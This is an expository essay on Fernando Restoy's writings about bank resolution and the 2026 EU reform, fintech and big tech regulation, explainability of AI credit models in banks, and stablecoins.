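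In *Post-turmoil bank failure management*, Restoy (2024) argued that authorities should plan for the resolution of every bank whose failure could harm the financial system, which the United States had not done. He also argued that the plans should contain several options. The Swiss authorities had prepared a huge bail-in for Credit Suisse, and he thought a prepared sale would have made the takeover smoother.

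He also argued that banks should meet their loss-absorbing requirement mainly with debt. Equity is the best protection while a bank is operating, but it tends to disappear as hidden losses surface, so little may be left when the authorities step in. American banks of the size that failed had no specific requirement to hold such debt. Smaller banks under the SRB did have a loss-absorbing requirement, but on average they met more than 60% of it with equity. The 6 of capital and bonds in the illustration could easily have been 12 a year earlier.

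Restoy's most important change of view concerned public money. In 2020 he wanted to restrict its use in liquidations. After 2023 he still wanted to keep it to a minimum, but he no longer thought any framework could rule it out for a systemic bank. A bank may also need cash immediately after a resolution, before its customers trust it again, so he wanted a public guarantee that would let the central bank lend to it even if it lacked the usual collateral. The Single Resolution Fund held only €80 billion, and a planned credit line would raise its lending capacity to about €140 billion, which he considered small for a systemic crisis.

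In a speech quoted by Starling Insights, Restoy traced both the 2008 crisis and the failures of 2023 to poor risk management and unsustainable business models, which he said "can only be explained by a deficient culture and poor governance." He therefore wanted to prevent failures by shifting the emphasis from regulation to supervision. In September 2025 he discussed the role of supervision in *Towards a more efficient EU prudential framework* (2025), a speech to a task force on the EU's regulatory structures.

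A supervisor can question a bank's business model, which a capital ratio does not measure, so the advice is sensible, but "only" is too strong. Restoy himself had found that a rule on loss-absorbing debt was missing in the American cases, and better supervision would not have supplied it.

### The European reform of 2026

The European Commission had meanwhile proposed a reform close to the 2020 paper on its central point. It would have ranked all deposits equally and kept the cap based on the insurer's net loss. It would also have let the insurer's contribution count towards the 8%, giving more mid-sized banks access to the resolution fund. Restoy called the proposal highly valuable and urged the other EU institutions to preserve its main features.

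According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), the Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to keep the existing ranking of depositors and insisted on stricter safeguards for deposit insurance money. One idea in the negotiations was to keep the ranking but count the insurer's costs more flexibly, for example by including indirect effects on other banks. Restoy objected in 2024 that countries would then calculate the cap on the insurer's support in different ways, and nobody could be sure how much support was available.

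At a forum in September 2025, a banking industry representative objected that resolution was "designed for the few, not the many" and that it was no place to experiment with deposit insurance funds, according to Eurofi's *EU bank crisis management framework* (2025). Others worried that a stronger safety net would encourage banks to take risks. ECB Banking Supervision replied that shareholders and creditors would still pay first, followed by the banks' own fund. The SRB had earlier recognised the problem of deposit-funded banks, but stressed that somebody must bear the losses and that these banks, too, must become resolvable.

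The EU adopted the reform on 30 March 2026. It entered into force on 10 May, but most of the new resolution rules will apply only from 11 May 2028 (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026, *CMDI legislation published in the OJ*).

| | Restoy and colleagues, 2020 | Commission's proposal | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of deposits | All equal | All equal | Insured deposits first |
| Cap on the insurer's contribution | Net loss in a liquidation | Net loss in a liquidation | All the bank's insured deposits, and normally 62.5% of the insurer's target fund |
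| The 8% rule | Unchanged | Insurer's money counts towards it | Insurer's money counts, up to €80 billion in assets and under other conditions |
| Loss-absorbing requirement | Lower if a sale is likely | SRB may adjust it for banks it plans to sell | No reduction for expected insurance money |
| European deposit insurance | In a second stage | No | No |

Restoy and his co-authors had wanted to change the ranking and keep the cap, but the legislators kept the ranking and changed the cap. In the illustration, if the bank has €20 billion in assets and meets the conditions, its investors lose their 6, the insurer adds 2 to reach the required 8, and the resolution fund provides the remaining 4. The sale can then go ahead, which was impossible under the old rules, but the insurer pays 2 for a bank whose liquidation would have cost it nothing. The industry's complaint about the use of insurance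 money therefore applies more strongly to the law than to Restoy's plan.

Restoy, Vrbaski and Walters made a similar point in July 2026, in an assessment for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). They expected the reform to do more good than harm, but they found several weak points:

- Where the insurer contributes without the resolution fund, the law bases its payment on the value of the assets and does not specify how to measure it. In the illustration, an accountant's figure of 92 would produce a payment of 2, although the buyer needs 6.
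- Above €80 billion in assets, the insurer's money cannot help a bank reach the 8%. The authors called this threshold somewhat arbitrary. It could shut the fund to a larger bank whose equity had disappeared, and whose failure would do more damage.
- Public money remains easier to obtain in a national liquidation than in a European resolution, so a government could still do what Italy did in 2017.

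They also contrasted the law with a British reform of 2025, which created a new source of money for selling small failed banks and cut the loss-absorbing requirement for banks that would be sold this way if they failed. Dominique Laboureix, who chairs the SRB, had already conceded that the final deal might be less ambitious than the Commission's proposal, but in *Towards a simpler, stronger Banking Union* (Laboureix, 2025) he welcomed it as an important step.

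In Paris that September, Restoy discussed the wider system, drawing on *What needs to be done to improve the efficiency* (Restoy and Walters, 2026). He said that too many authorities take part when a bank fails. The SRB has to involve the European Central Bank, the Commission, national authorities and sometimes the Council, partly because the EU treaties limit the discretion of agencies. Only a treaty change could remove that constraint, and he did not expect one soon. But legislators could harmonise insolvency law, simplify the loss-absorbing requirement, ease access to the resolution fund and allow public support in exceptional cases.

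This differs considerably from his position in 2020. The earlier paper ruled out changing the 8% rule as too difficult politically, and tried to close the gap between the two procedures by making liquidation aid harder to get. Restoy now wants to close it mainly by making resolution more generous. The failures of 2023 support his view, since both the American and Swiss authorities turned to public support when they were frightened. He has said less about how to stop governments from treating every case as exceptional. Others also worry about the lack of a European backstop. The EU was among the jurisdictions with a failing grade in Wood (2026), *Q&A*, an interview with John Schindler of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

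### A single banking market

Restoy also thinks Europe still has mostly national banking markets because its arrangements for failing banks are unfinished. In a conversation in Madrid in February 2026, he said that the lack of an integrated market was European banks' great competitiveness problem, according to the Instituto Español de Banca y Finanzas (IEBF (2026)). He agreed with his host, Francisco Uría, that institutional complexity was part of the problem with regulation.

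In Paris, Restoy argued that a country that may have to pay for a bank's failure has good reason to keep the bank's capital and cash within its borders, even when the parent company is foreign. This ring-fencing removes much of the benefit of running one bank across several countries. He concluded that governments would have to share the cost of failures before they could lift these barriers. He dismissed smaller fixes, such as cutting reporting requirements, as "little more than tinkering around the edges".

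The logic is sound, but the proposal needs the agreement of the governments that have blocked European deposit insurance for a decade. In its communication of July 2026, the Commission promised a proposal to review how deposit protection and crisis management are financed. Restoy found this somewhat encouraging, although the Commission did not directly mention a common scheme.

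## Publications on fintech, big tech and artificial intelligence

Restoy's other major subject in Basel is companies that offer financial services without being banks. They include start-ups, usually called fintechs, and big techs, such as Ant Group and Tencent in China or Amazon and Apple in the United States, which already have a huge customer base when they enter finance. In 2021 he published a sole-authored paper on the rules for such firms. He then co-wrote papers on big techs in 2022 and on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025. All three appeared in a non-binding FSI series.

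### "Same activity, same regulation"

The slogan came from the banking industry. A banking group's capital and liquidity rules also cover any subsidiary that handles payments, while a technology company that handles the same payments needs only a payments licence. Banks therefore asked for activity-based regulation, which applies to anyone who provides a given service. It would replace much of the existing entity-based regulation, which applies to a firm because of what it is or how large it is.

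Restoy's main point in *Fintech regulation* (February 2021) was that two firms can provide the same service and still create different risks. In *Regulating fintech* (June 2021), a speech to a working group of the European Parliament, he used the example of lending, where the risk a firm poses depends on whether it lends its own money, money it has borrowed on the markets or the public's deposits.

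Suppose three firms each lend 100 to households on identical terms, and borrowers fail to repay 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Lender | Source of the 100 | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finance company | 100 from its owners | The owners, who still have 90 |
| Credit company | 20 from its owners, 80 from bondholders | The owners, who still have 10 |
| Bank | 8 from its owners, 92 from depositors | The owners lose all 8, and depositors or their insurer lose 2 |

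At the bank, but not at the finance company, the loss reaches people who thought their money was safe. Depositors can also withdraw on demand, so even a rumour of the loss could force the bank to sell its loans in a hurry. Banks therefore need capital and liquidity rules that the finance company does not need.

Borrowers, however, face much the same risks from all three kinds of lender. Any lender can hide its charges, and criminals can launder money through any of them. Restoy accepted activity-based rules for consumer protection and against money laundering, and he found that the main European and American rules in both areas already covered every licensed provider. He conceded that supervisors seemed to enforce them more strictly on banks, partly because different authorities oversee different kinds of firm. He thought it would help to organise supervision by purpose instead of by sector.

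Restoy wanted a mix of both approaches for competition and for operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep working through an outage or a cyberattack. Competition authorities mostly acted after the event, and by then a platform might have done permanent damage to its rivals. He preferred to restrict in advance some big tech practices, such as bundling services or setting unfair conditions for joining a platform.

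Contrary to what the banks had asked for, Restoy saw "a strong case for relying more, and not less, on entity-based rules". He agreed that regulation was uneven, but wanted to even it out mainly by adding rules for big techs. He also ranked a level playing field below financial stability, market integrity and consumer protection in the conclusions reprinted in Skinner (2021), *Creating a level playing field for regulating FinTech*.

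The banks' case was stronger than their slogan. Restoy acknowledged, in the introduction reprinted in riskcompliance.biz's *Fintech regulation* (2021), that rules for banks alone raise their costs and that unjustified differences in regulation could put financial stability at risk. Santiago Fernández de Lis, an economist at the Spanish bank BBVA, argued for equal conditions for all providers in a report summarised in BBVA's *Fintech regulation*. Linklaters' *How level should the regulatory playing field be* quotes a more careful version of the argument, that activities creating the same risks should come under the same rules.

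That wording is hard to dispute, and Restoy's lending example is consistent with it. The difficult case is the bank's payments subsidiary, which takes no deposits and may look just like its competitor. Restoy argues that supervisors must look at the whole group, because the risks come from the combination of its activities. This is a good reason to count the subsidiary's possible losses when setting the group's capital, but a weaker reason to apply every other bank rule to the subsidiary, such as the rules on senior staff pay.

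The European Union has since moved closer to his position on competition. Its Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, restricts in advance a list of practices by the largest platforms. The European Commission had proposed the act shortly before his paper came out, so he was supporting an existing proposal. The American competition bill he cited in the June speech never became law.

### What separate licences miss

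Restoy had still said little about how to regulate a big tech group as a whole. Later in 2021 he co-wrote *Regulating big techs in finance* with Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, a short bulletin that drew attention to market power and the control of data. *Big tech regulation*, which he also co-wrote, with Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, set out a detailed proposal in October 2022.

They began with how big techs grow. Each new service attracts users, the users generate data, and the company uses the data to design and sell the next service. A shopping platform knows or can estimate what its customers earn and spend, which is very useful for lending. A big tech can therefore become dominant in finance much faster than a start-up.

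The paper sketches a group that consists of an online shop, a cloud computing business, a payments company, an insurer and a lender. The payments company and the insurer need licences. The lender may not, since most EU member states did not regulate lending by non-banks in 2022. Each licence covers one company or, at most, part of the group, and a good deal can go wrong in between:

- The shop gains when the lender is generous with credit to shoppers, while the losses fall on the lender, and only later.
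- All five businesses may depend on the same data and computer systems, so one fault can stop them together. Local outages at Meta and at Amazon's cloud business in late 2021 disrupted their services worldwide.
- Banks rent computing from the same cloud business, so the fault can spread well beyond the group.
- A supervisor who wants to investigate may have no legal right to information from the companies without a licence.

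Higher capital requirements would do little about most of this, because the group may be solvent. The existing rules for financial conglomerates did not fit either. The EU's rules covered groups that combined insurance with banking or securities, and the US rules applied only to groups that included a bank. China had gone furthest, but its rules applied only to the financial part of a group and did not explicitly count payments companies as financial.

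Ehrentraud and colleagues distinguished three ways of dealing with the problem:

| Option | What the company would have to do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Stay out of regulated financial services | Customers lose new services and a source of competition |
| Segregation | Move its financial businesses into a separate holding company with its own capital and, in the strict version, stop sharing data and technology with them | The company loses its main advantage in finance and may leave |
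| Inclusion | Accept rules for the whole group, which the parent company must carry out, and control what its businesses share | Supervision becomes complicated, and the burden may be excessive if finance is a small part of the group |

They rejected restriction as "overly intrusive". Segregation was appealingly simple, and China was already using a version of it. But barriers inside a group may fail in a crisis, when they matter most. And a big tech that cannot use its customer data has little reason to offer loans, so segregation could amount to restriction in practice.

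The paper did not formally choose between segregation and inclusion, but it worked out only inclusion in detail. Under inclusion, a group with significant financial business would become a "big tech financial group". The paper gave as example thresholds a financial business that makes up 20% of the group's assets or revenues, or that has $5 billion of assets, and suggested that crossing any one threshold might be enough. In that case, a company that earned $12 billion of its $400 billion revenue from finance would be far below 20% of revenues, but would still qualify if it held $8 billion in financial assets.

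The parent company would need customers' informed consent before passing the shop's data to the lender. It would have to record each transfer of data and its purpose, and price transactions between its subsidiaries as if they were unrelated companies. It would also have to map which businesses depended on which systems, and run exercises to prepare for the failure of those systems. The group as a whole would face capital requirements only if it was already covered by the rules for other financial groups, which most big techs were not. One authority would supervise the parent, with help from data protection and competition authorities and from supervisors abroad.

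In a BIS working paper, the economist Luigi Zingales (2022) argued that digital markets tend towards monopoly, that only structural measures to restore competition can solve the problem, and that no national regulator could impose them. He was writing about digital markets in general, but his argument counts against inclusion, which would supervise a dominant group without breaking it up. Restoy and his co-authors had a partial answer, since their plan included rules against unfair practices and a call for international guidance. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of big techs in finance, which a break-up might destroy.

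A more practical difficulty is that inclusion depends on a supervisor who understands a big tech's inner workings, and Restoy and his co-authors wrote that no outsider could do so from what the company disclosed. The reporting duties would help, but the supervisor would still depend on the company for most of what it knew. Segregation would require less of everyone, and they may have given it up a little too easily.

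By 2026 the EU had adopted several pieces of the plan separately. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services without consent. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has let European authorities oversee the technology companies that finance depends on most, including the big cloud businesses. The EU has also widened the definitions that determine which fintech groups come under consolidated bank supervision. But neither the EU nor the United States has created a category like the big tech financial group, so several authorities with different aims are still responsible for the connections between a group's businesses.

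### Explaining the decisions of AI models

Banks and insurers also use technology that they do not fully understand. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), including Restoy, considered what a supervisor should do when a bank cannot explain why its AI model refused a loan.

Supervisors want models to be explainable for several reasons. A model may underestimate risk for years before losses appear, and its results are hard to challenge if nobody understands how it produced them. It may also discriminate unlawfully against some customers. Some banks have also begun to use machine learning to calculate how much capital they need, where a mistake weakens the bank directly.

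The paper found only a handful of national authorities with general guidelines on managing the risks of models, in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these guidelines did not mention explainability, but they required directors to understand a model and independent experts to judge whether its design was sound. They also required more checks on riskier models. As a result, the paper noted, explanations are most important for the models that lack them. Models bought from other companies are even harder to understand. In a British survey, half of the firms said that they only partly understood the AI they used because they relied on outside suppliers.

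A person can follow every step of a simple model, such as a decision tree. To explain a complex model's answer, analysts apply a separate technique afterwards. The best known, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

Suppose a model estimates a 5% risk of default for an average applicant and 12% for a particular woman. Knowing only her income would raise the estimate from 5% to 8%, and knowing only her debts would raise it to 10%. SHAP adds the two facts in both possible orders and averages the effect of each. Income adds 3 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. Debts add 5 points if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their share is 4.5. The two shares add up to the full difference of 7 points.

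Another technique, LIME, runs the model many times on slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For example, it might show that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

All of these describe the model from the outside. The shares in the SHAP example add up exactly, but they may not reflect how the model reached 12%. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and an explanation that works for one group of customers may fail for the rest. There is no agreed test of which explanation is correct. A developer can also manipulate a model so that its explanations are plausible but misleading.

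Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder still to explain. They have billions of parameters, and because they select each word partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. Many can produce an explanation of their reasoning on request, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warned that it may not match what happened inside the model. A bank that rents a model usually does not know what data the developer trained it on.

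### When performance could outweigh explanation

Restoy and his co-authors thought that banning models nobody can explain would deprive banks and their customers of better risk management. They preferred to have developers justify a complex model by testing it against simpler ones in a range of situations. The supervisor could grant a waiver if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" and fell only a little short of the explainability standard. The leeway would depend on how much harm the model could do.

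The waiver would come with safeguards. The bank, and sometimes an outside party, would repeatedly test whether the model gave consistent results. The safeguards would also include closer human oversight, better control of data and automatic switches to stop the model in extreme conditions. For important uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a flaw.

Models that calculate capital would face tighter limits. Supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of loan, or apply a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5. With a hypothetical 85% floor for AI models, the bank would have to use 85, a reduction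 of 15 rather than 27.5.

The floor is the most convincing of these safeguards because it works even if nobody understands the model. The others have gaps. Testing for consistency will catch an erratic model but not one that is consistently unfair. Bad loans often take years to show up, so a bank that is ready to withdraw a model at once could still learn of the flaw too late.

The strongest criticism concerns the techniques. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, urges policymakers to distinguish clearly between models that people can understand from the start and explanations added afterwards, especially where the stakes are high. Restoy and his co-authors recognised this distinction, but for critical decisions they would accept either an inherently explainable model or a black box with sufficiently informative techniques. Given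 the defects they listed, they could reasonably have preferred the explainable model more firmly.

In 2023, Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute also questioned whether complex models always predict better, a doubt the paper mentions in a footnote. The waiver largely addresses this doubt, because a model would not get one unless it was shown to be superior.

Other critics worry about requiring too much explanation. According to *SAFE Policy Letter 114*, from a research institute in Frankfurt, lenders who face unpredictable disclosure duties may simplify their models and narrow their lending criteria. Some borrowers would then pay the wrong price or get no loan. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* uses a model of two competing firms to question whether full transparency always benefits customers. Both papers support the case for some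 flexibility, though not necessarily in calculating bank capital.

Official guidance has followed the paper's general direction more than its boldest idea. In the same week, Canada published its final guideline on model risk, which explicitly covers AI and takes effect in 2027. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a framework for managing AI risk in finance, according to GFMA's *AI Newsletter February 2026* (2026). That summer the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on 12 principles for governing AI and managing its risks, according to Funcas' *Nota OFT 28 2026* (2026). The Basel Committee has not adopted a separate output floor for AI models.

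Some attention has also shifted to cyber risk. FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned in August 2026 that the most immediate danger to finance from the most advanced AI was its effect on cyber risk, according to the FSB's *Financial Innovation*. Explaining the models a bank uses does little to protect it from attackers using other models.

### Stablecoins and his remarks in 2026

Restoy comes closer to the slogan he rejected in 2021 when he discusses stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise a steady value, usually one dollar. The 2022 paper said that issuers and related firms should be treated comparably to banks, money market funds or asset custodians, to the extent that they do similar things. It also warned that a widely used token could cause trouble throughout the financial system if people stopped trusting the issuer's promise.

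The EU now lets only banks and licensed electronic money institutions issue tokens tied to a single official currency. The American GENIUS Act of 2025 also allows other approved issuers, but it bars publicly traded non-financial companies unless a committee of officials unanimously agrees to admit them. For a big tech company that wants to issue its own dollar token, this comes close to the restriction that Restoy and his co-authors had considered too intrusive.

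The 2025 paper remains his most detailed statement on AI. In Madrid in February 2026, he named technological disruption as one of three major risks for banks and the financial system, along with the growing weight of non-bank finance and the spread of crypto, IEBF reported. He was more specific about crypto, saying that dollar stablecoins are fairly easy to obtain in emerging economies that limit cross-border money flows and can weaken monetary control there.

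People who fear inflation in such a country can move their savings into digital dollars without going through a local bank. As more of them do so, the central bank's interest rate has less effect on what they spend and save. American and European rules can make the tokens safer to hold, but that could make this problem worse.
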